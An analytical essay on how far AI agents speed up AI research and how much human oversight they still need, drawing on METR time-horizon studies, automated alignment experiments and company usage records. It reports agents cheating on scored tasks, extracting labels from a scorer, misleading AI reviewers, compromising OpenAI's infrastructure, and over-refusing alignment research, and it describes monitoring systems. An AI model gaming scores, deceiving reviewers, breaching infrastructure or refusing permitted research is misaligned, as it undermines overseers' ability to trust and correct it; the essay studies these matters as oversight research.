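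### Limits of the measurements

METR warns that its horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, which is why the 50% horizon for Mythos Preview could plausibly be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The people METR timed also had little background on each task, like new employees. Someone who knew the project might need much less time, so an AI that does a "12-hour task" may save a research team fewer than 12 hours.

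The trend is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's estimates of those times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The trend would stay the same, so the shift might not matter to a forecaster, but it would matter a great deal to a researcher deciding whether to leave a three-hour task unchecked.

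Cheating can distort the results even more. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and found that at least 16% of the apparent successes were illegitimate. METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours when counting cheating as failure, 71 hours when excluding runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when counting cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

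The gap between 11 and 71 hours may overstate the benefit of making that model honest. The model may have cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do, and leaving those out would make it look more capable than it was. METR could produce the three figures only because it checks for cheating. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. An automatic score on a long task therefore still needs some human checking.

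METR published results from an extended set of tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. For the models in Metavert's table, the 80% horizon is roughly a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 10 hours.

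### Capabilities tasks

Some of METR's tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems that METR released in 2024. In each problem, agents and human experts try to improve a number, such as the running time of a training script. In the original tests, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents when both had eight hours, and twice as high when both had 32. Those agents are long out of date, but the pattern helps explain what the time horizon measures. The agents were already good at quick attempts but lacked the ability to keep making progress.

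METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used a very similar problem to measure how much agents help people. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

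This design counts people's time, including any time they spend checking. But the two models differ in both ability and trustworthiness, so the pilot can't show that trust caused any of the gain. Trust probably mattered little on this task, since anyone can time the script and compare its output with the original.

### Agents that supervise a stronger model

Anthropic has tested agents on safety research that also has a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model trains on those labels. The agents try to make the larger model perform as well as if it had trained on the correct labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

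The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

> gap recovered = (result with the method − small model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − small model's result)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the answers right and the larger one would get 80% if it trained on the correct labels. A method that brings the larger model to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

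The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents using Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison favours the agents, because the two people were adapting known methods while the agents could try anything and submit any number of answers for scoring.

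The results were mixed outside the original task. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the high-scoring methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, and they had tried only one simple way of doing so.

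The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. On the coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They could also extract correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents got around attempts to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

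Some of the tricks also worked on the test data that Wen and colleagues had set aside for each task, so even a good result on unfamiliar questions didn't prove that a method was sound. The researchers therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

People still had to choose the problem, remove shortcuts from the data, and check whether the final methods made sense. Wen and colleagues write that understanding and verifying the methods took far less time than inventing them would have. This time saving may not last, because they expect agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas that are hard to verify.

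### Agents that correct alignment failures

Chen and colleagues gave agents a wider range of safety problems. Each team of five agents, using Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one of ten failures, such as deception, flattery or following hidden instructions in a document. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, read the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks so that a method with no effect on one of them scored zero overall. A separate check disqualified any method that made the model significantly less capable.

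The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score on each failure, ranging from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a goal. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

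The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, which weakens this evidence against them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, and a second attempt might have fixed some of those failures. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is somewhat inflated. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine those methods.

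These methods held up better outside the original tests than the methods in the weak-to-strong study did. For all ten failures, the top method improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always worked in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

In a test closer to real use, the team had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the agent's roughly 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising for results on the same audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The experiment also didn't test whether the improvement would survive later training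 on other tasks.

Two AI monitors checked the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, and people didn't review each one. One monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and the other compared it with a short paper that the agent had to write before it saw any results. A later review by AI found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result.

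The true number could be higher, because the final reviewer was the same model that had done the research and may have shared its blind spots. The agents also weren't trying hard to avoid detection. In this study they never saw the test examples, which ruled out some of the tricks used in the weak-to-strong study. A few people can supervise a very large number of carefully designed experiments, but they then do much of their work before the experiments begin.

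Giving agents a starting point helped in one study but not in the other. In the weak-to-strong study, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, and giving each agent a different broad direction led to much better results. Chen and colleagues found that starting agents from researchers' specific ideas made no difference, even when each agent got a different one. A broad direction may keep agents from converging without tying them to a particular method. Wen and colleagues also found during development that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. So people may be able to intervene less without losing quality, at least when agents have a score to guide their work.

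### How scored safety tasks differ from scored capabilities tasks

The agents in the weak-to-strong study ran for five days, but the problem wasn't a five-day task in METR's sense. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Each training run in the study took less than two hours, and the agents could then get a score. They learned from earlier attempts, so the work was more than a series of separate tasks, but they used the scores to correct their work many times a day. A five-day project with no score until the end would be a much harder test.

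Agents can clearly make progress on scored problems in both fields, but a good score proves less in safety research. A researcher whose training script runs twice as fast and still produces the same model has what she wanted, but if her model does better on a deception benchmark, she still has to find out whether it deceives people less in real use. The safety experiments therefore needed additional datasets, larger models and production trials, and one of their best methods failed in production.

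Chen and colleagues worry that this difference will grow. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment took half an hour, but more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. If each test takes that long, alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

Agents may also refuse to do safety research. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) mentions internal evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute that Claude refuses alignment research too often. Studying deception can involve building a deceptive model, which an agent might mistake for misuse. If agents refuse such work, safety researchers could delegate less to them than capabilities researchers could, and trusting the agents more wouldn't help.

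### Research without a score

Africa divides alignment research into four kinds: carrying out a specified experiment, exploring a technical question, turning a vague concern into a precise question, and deciding which directions matter. In March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all of the first kind within 6 to 12 months. For the third kind, he expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive, with no dramatic change within 18 months, and he thought this kind of work was holding up most of the research programmes he was considering. Before the two Anthropic experiments started, people had already done that work by deciding what to measure.

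In its November update, METR tested this kind of work more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations that it could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rated the evaluations by Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast models are improving at them.

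Tests on other kinds of office research give a similar result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for Epoch's employees. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

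AI agents' weakness in designing evaluations matters particularly for safety research. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main limit on alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, which METR's staff found AI could not do well enough. Agents may therefore save researchers a lot of time on finding methods while increasing the need for human work on evaluations.

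### Varying alignment while ability stays the same

These experiments don't vary alignment alone either, but methods like those in Chen and colleagues' study could produce the two agents needed for a test that does. A company could train two versions of one model, giving only one of them additional training to report failures honestly and not to cheat. It would then have to confirm that the two were equally capable, using tasks where cheating is impossible, because unnoticed cheating could make the less honest version look more capable.

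Researchers would receive one version at random, as in METR's pilot. Half of the problems would come from capabilities research and half from safety research. Each half would include some problems that can be scored automatically and some that need human judgement. A separate team would later examine all the work much more closely to count the faults the researchers missed.

Half of the researchers would also see test results showing how honest their version was. If the more aligned agent saved time only for those researchers, alignment would speed up research only when people have evidence that the agent is aligned. If it saved time for everyone, part of the gain would come from better work or clearer reports rather than from knowing the agent could be trusted.

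The unscored safety problems would be the most informative part and also take the most work, because the second team would have to judge them without an answer key. The experimenters could plant some known faults to estimate how many that team misses, but they still could not directly count the faults that nobody recognises.

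## Company records of what is delegated and how often people step in

An experiment like that would take months and need an AI company's cooperation. AI companies already keep records of how their own researchers use agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic published some of them in 2026. These records cover real research instead of test problems, and they contain a lot about what people delegate, how often agents succeed and how often people intervene. They contain much less about how long people spend checking the agents' work.

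### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how agents spread through the company's research organisation from January. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including time run by agents that other agents started. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's later figures.

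Running time is a poor measure of useful work, but it limits how closely people can supervise. Before June, people in OpenAI's research organisation worked more hours than the agents did, so they could have spent over an hour on each agent-hour. A researcher who did nothing but supervise would have 19 minutes for each agent-hour at 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher, and less than 11 minutes at 5.7. The comparison is rough, because an agent that watches a training run overnight may leave only a line or two to read. OpenAI also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

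OpenAI sorted its agents' output using the task list by Denain, Kwon and Ho. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs.

Some of this replaced help from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its office hours. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. Researchers can delegate this work without trusting an agent much, because they can usually see whether the experiment runs again.

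High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes, which understates the importance of planning. A decision to drop a line of research may take one sentence, while the code to continue it could take thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI reports that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

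Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same division of labour as at OpenAI in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Experts may specify tasks better, or they may be quicker to see whether a result is right, which would let them delegate more without trusting the agent more than beginners do.

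People are also trying longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task of more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. A single request is enough to count, so the figure doesn't show whether people rely on agents for tasks this long.

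### Success, with and without help

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. OpenAI wrote that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks.

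In November the company published a second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI gives its estimates of how often agents completed delegated tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Task length | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running finished models for users.

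Human help may account for much of the agents' success on the longer tasks. In March, agents completed 13% of these tasks without help. If people intervened in more than half of the successes that month, the total success rate was above 26%. Some of the tasks where people intervened might have succeeded anyway, because people also intervene when they change their minds about what they want.

The number of tasks with an intervention doesn't show how much time people spent intervening. On a six-hour task, three five-minute corrections hardly reduce the benefit of delegating, but spending two hours rewriting the agent's code uses up a third of the time that delegation was meant to save. Both cases would appear in OpenAI's figure as a task with at least one intervention.

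OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, as well as data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Excluding the uncertain tasks could change the success rate a lot. If 35 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 25 are uncertain, the published rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 60%. A large share of the uncertain tasks is probably research without a clear right answer, so the published rates may be least informative about conceptual work, where greater trust could save the most checking.

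A classifier can also count faulty work as a success before anyone finds the fault. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In ordinary research, faults may take much longer to find.

The increase from 23% to 46% may not come entirely from better agents, because researchers also changed what they delegated. Agents succeed at 25% of inference coding tasks and 79% of checks on training runs. If researchers had delegated only inference coding in March, and by October 39% of their tasks were checks on training runs and the rest still inference coding, the overall rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without agents improving at either.

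That example is extreme, but part of the real increase may have the same cause, since watching training runs was one of the categories that grew between January and August. Researchers may also have learned which three-hour coding tasks an agent can handle and stopped delegating the others. But as agents improve, researchers also give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving its newest agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

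Researchers' comments help explain why people still intervene so often. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality AI output. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for the initial training of the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

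OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Researchers can evidently find agents extremely useful without trusting their judgement, so heavy use isn't good evidence of trust.

### Research that Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate does not measure how often Claude succeeded.

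"Led" corresponds to level 4 on Denain, Kwon and Ho's scale from 0 to 5, so a person still supervises the work and approves the output. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, describes how Anthropic made the estimate. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people at the company did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

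Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work or led it. It collaborated without leading on roughly two-thirds of the work. None of the work reached level 5, where people are hardly involved.

The 26% is limited evidence of how much people check Claude's work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude leads the work whether the engineer approves the repair immediately or spends an hour reading the code and repeating the tests. A reduction in checking therefore doesn't show up on the scale until the person does almost none of the task.

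Claude's ratings might overstate its own contribution, and a second copy of Claude could easily make the same mistake. According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by human working time. If that means the time people currently spend, a task counts for less once an agent has taken over most of it, and the index would understate how much work AI leads. The task list comes from July. If Anthropic also used it for February, a change in the mix of tasks can't explain the increase, but the list would leave out anything people had stopped doing by July.

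Figures for AI-written code are much higher than 26%, but they measure something different. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026). If an engineer has Claude write nearly every line but directs the work closely and reads everything, the task would still be below level 4.

### How approval and interruption change with experience

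Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how much freedom people give Claude Code. It covers users in general, not only AI researchers. By default, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can instead choose to approve everything automatically.

New users did this in about 20% of sessions and people with about 750 sessions did it in over 40%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a reference site that summarises the study. A turn is a stretch of work that Claude does before it stops and waits for the user.

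As people gain experience with an agent, they give it more freedom and also interrupt it more often. Someone who approves each command can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she approves everything automatically, she has to interrupt the agent to stop it. This pattern suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent, by watching for problems and intervening rather than approving each action.

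Automatic approval also does not mean that people check less. A programmer can let an agent run for an hour without permission requests and then read every line it wrote, while someone who carefully approves each command might never test the result.

The comparison between new and experienced users could also mislead, because the experienced group leaves out everyone who stopped using the product. Suppose 20 out of 100 new users approve everything automatically. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the other 80 do, 40% of those who remain approve everything automatically, though nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic could rule this out by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

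The study also found that Claude Code's longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from less than 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth came from a very small share of the work. Turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic considers a sign that model capability wasn't the only cause, because in that case they should have lengthened suddenly when a better model came out.

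Anthropic calls the gap between what models can handle and what people let them do a *deployment overhang*. To show its size, the company cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. But that estimate measures how long tasks take people, whereas a 45-minute turn measures how long Claude works. People who need most results to be right also have good reason to delegate tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon, so not all of the overhang is ability that more trust would put to use.

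Automatic systems do most of the monitoring inside Anthropic. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026. A system that checks actions before agents take them blocked about 1 in 47,000. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and about 50 of those go to a person.

If a person needed an hour for each of those 50 transcripts, the reviews would occupy little more than one full-time employee. Monitoring therefore seems to take very little human time compared with checking, so greater trust couldn't save much monitoring time. The low blocking rate isn't strong evidence that Anthropic's agents are aligned, because the system may miss some harmful actions. It may also block harmless ones.

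### Capability, warranted trust and habit

People might delegate more because agents have become more capable, because better evidence has made it reasonable to trust them, or because people have become used to them. Only the second reason supports the argument that alignment research speeds up other research by giving people good reason to trust agents. Each reason would leave a different pattern in the records.

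| Reason for more delegation | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Higher capability | Agents need less help with the same tasks, especially after a new model comes out |
| Higher warranted trust | People check less after getting new evidence about an agent, and missed faults don't become more common |
| Habit | People check less as they gain experience, whatever the agent's record |

Greater capability surely explains part of the growth. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's rising success rates probably also reflect greater capability, though the changing mix of tasks makes it hard to know how much. A researcher who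 notices such improvements has reason to delegate more, even if she has learned nothing about the agent's honesty.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They approve out of habit, not because they have good evidence that the agent is trustworthy, and may approve a dangerous command without reading it after 99 harmless ones. If they turn the requests off, the statistics show them giving the agent more autonomy, though their supervision has barely changed.

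Trust and habit are difficult to separate in Anthropic's approval data because both would make approval rise with experience. A user who has seen Claude complete 750 sessions has learned something about its reliability, so it may be reasonable for her to approve more. But she has also clicked "approve" many times and may now do it out of habit.

Much of the evidence about an old model doesn't apply to its replacement, so a careful user should supervise the new model more closely for a while, whereas someone acting out of habit would carry on as before. Anthropic's finding that the longest turns grew smoothly across releases fits habit slightly better, since users don't seem to have become more cautious with each new model. However, that finding covers only a tiny share of turns, and users may reasonably have relied on Anthropic's own tests of each model.

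Comparing tasks would also help distinguish well-founded trust from habit. Someone whose trust is well founded should let an agent reformat a chart freely but still check commands that could delete a dataset before approving them. If she approves both equally fast, habit is the more likely explanation. Companies already record each approved command and the time of approval, so they could probably test this without asking users to do anything new.

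Separating warranted trust from capability requires a case where only one of them changes. A new model usually changes both. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it tightened security on a service it used for training. The discovery gave the company less reason to trust its agents but didn't change what they could do, so this episode may be more informative than months of steadily growing use.

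Even if warranted trust has a clear effect, that trust might come from the agent's better record on ordinary bugs rather than from alignment. To attribute the effect to alignment, a company would also need to record when its evidence about the agent's honesty improved, and whether people then checked its work less on tasks where its success rate had stayed the same.

### The data that companies could collect

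*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the March 2026 paper that warned safety research may be harder to speed up, proposes metrics that would fill many of these gaps. It defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight includes understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors.

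Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce more experiments and code for people to review, and researchers who do less of the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. But agents also leave extensive logs, and delegation gives researchers more time for oversight. According to the paper, researchers may instead spend that time on capabilities research, which could further increase the need for oversight.

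Several of its metrics would help to test the argument about trust:

| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | To calculate the hours people spend supervising each unit of agent work |
| Lists of what agents have permission to do | To see whether companies give agents more freedom after new evidence, or simply over time |
| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | To find out whether more faults got through when people checked less |
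| Incidents in which AI subverted oversight | To look for failures of alignment as well as honest bugs |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | To see whether people delegate work where mistakes do the most harm |
| Staff surveys and randomised comparisons | To compare the gains of safety teams with those of other teams |

According to the paper, time records, permission lists and data on high-stakes decisions are the easiest starting points for tracking oversight. Tracking incidents would take somewhat more effort, and reviewing past oversight would take the most. But without those reviews, a company can't tell whether its researchers have saved time or only stopped noticing faults.

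With time records, a company could calculate a simple ratio for each team:

> oversight per unit of AI work = (hours specifying, intervening and checking) ÷ (total task length of the agent work the team used)

Suppose a capabilities team spends 20 hours supervising agent work that would have taken skilled people 200 hours, which is 6 minutes of oversight per hour of work. A safety team spends 20 hours supervising work that would have taken them 50 hours, which is 24 minutes per hour. Six months later, the capabilities team spends 5 minutes per hour and the safety team spends 12. If each team is still delegating the same kinds of tasks as before, the safety team has saved 12 minutes of oversight per hour of work, compared with 1 minute for the capabilities team.

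Suppose a review then finds that the share of the safety team's published results with faults has risen from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. At least some of the time saved came from checking too little, and the team may lose it again repairing those faults. If the fault rate had stayed the same, the saving would be real, and the company could look at what happened just before oversight fell. A new model would suggest that oversight fell because of greater capability, while new evidence about the existing model's honesty would suggest that it fell because of greater trust.

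OpenAI's September figures combine its whole research organisation, so they don't show whether safety researchers supervise agents more closely or save more time than their colleagues. The company could produce separate figures from records it already analyses, though some projects would be hard to classify as safety research or other research. For example, a method for detecting when agents cheat makes models safer and also prevents wasted training runs.

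Outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Companies have some reason to withhold details of how they work, because these could help competitors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies report confidentially to governments, which could then publish totals for the industry. It also recommends that third parties develop software for recording researchers' time.

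Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access to data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could compare time records with later faults and incidents even if the company kept the details of its research secret. How much they could publish is less certain. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

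## Measurements and surveys of how much research has sped up

Agents do much of the research work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but that alone doesn't mean that either company is progressing faster. The agents' output could be of little value, or it could be waiting for chips and human reviewers. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public attempt to find out whether a company's progress has sped up.

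### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff had access to Anthropic for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined records of computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models.

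The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can only track progress for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. The index combines many benchmarks, estimating each one's difficulty and each model's capability, to put models from different years on one scale. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, models are improving 1.9 times as fast.

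METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress at its old pace in one year. But the 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scale has no natural unit, so analysts also have to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The wider the gap they assume between hard tasks and very hard ones, the more progress a model counts as having made when it crosses that gap. Most of the alternative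 assumptions METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so adding those developers' models could distort the comparison. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes its later pace look more impressive.

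Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

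Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

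### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess is right and Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI has added about 0.8 times the old rate, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old rate, AI has added about a third of the old rate.

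Some interviews fit the argument about delegation. One researcher told METR that some experiments never used to happen because coding a single idea could take two days. With AI's help, people now test many more ideas. But another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the evidence that Anthropic redacted includes detailed estimates of AI's contribution, data on algorithmic improvements and intermediate measures from training. Anthropic said that publishing this information could help other developers speed up. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

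People at Anthropic were still closely involved in the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers saw early signs of it doing so. If METR is right about the cause, progress can roughly double while people still direct the work and approve the results.

### Whether human checking is the bottleneck

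*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against a strong version of the claim that checking limits research. If people had to check all of the agents' work as carefully as before, their hours would eventually cap how much work a company could use, however many agents it ran. Either Anthropic is still well below that cap, or people have been doing less checking per unit of work.

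But checking can slow research a great deal without setting a limit on its speed. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold labour uplift at Anthropic, which would mean that the remaining human work in a piece of research has to fit into a tenth of the time the research used to take. If half of that time were spent on checking and people could safely stop, the uplift would double to twentyfold and algorithmic progress would speed up by about 41%. An outside evaluator who saw the company's research accelerating might find no bottleneck, even though lighter checking would be extremely valuable to the company.

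METR's main measure covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to check because an automatic test can score them. A company could get much better at these tasks while its reviewers fell further behind on everything else. METR acknowledges that the link between this measure and messier work is uncertain.

Anthropic expects human review to limit the pace of AI development under some conditions. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, a post about the growing share of AI development that it delegates to AI. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), once AI writes code as well as people do, people's part in coding shrinks to reviewing it, and they become the bottleneck if they can't review as fast as Claude writes. They would still choose the problems, judge whether results are credible, and abandon unpromising lines of work.

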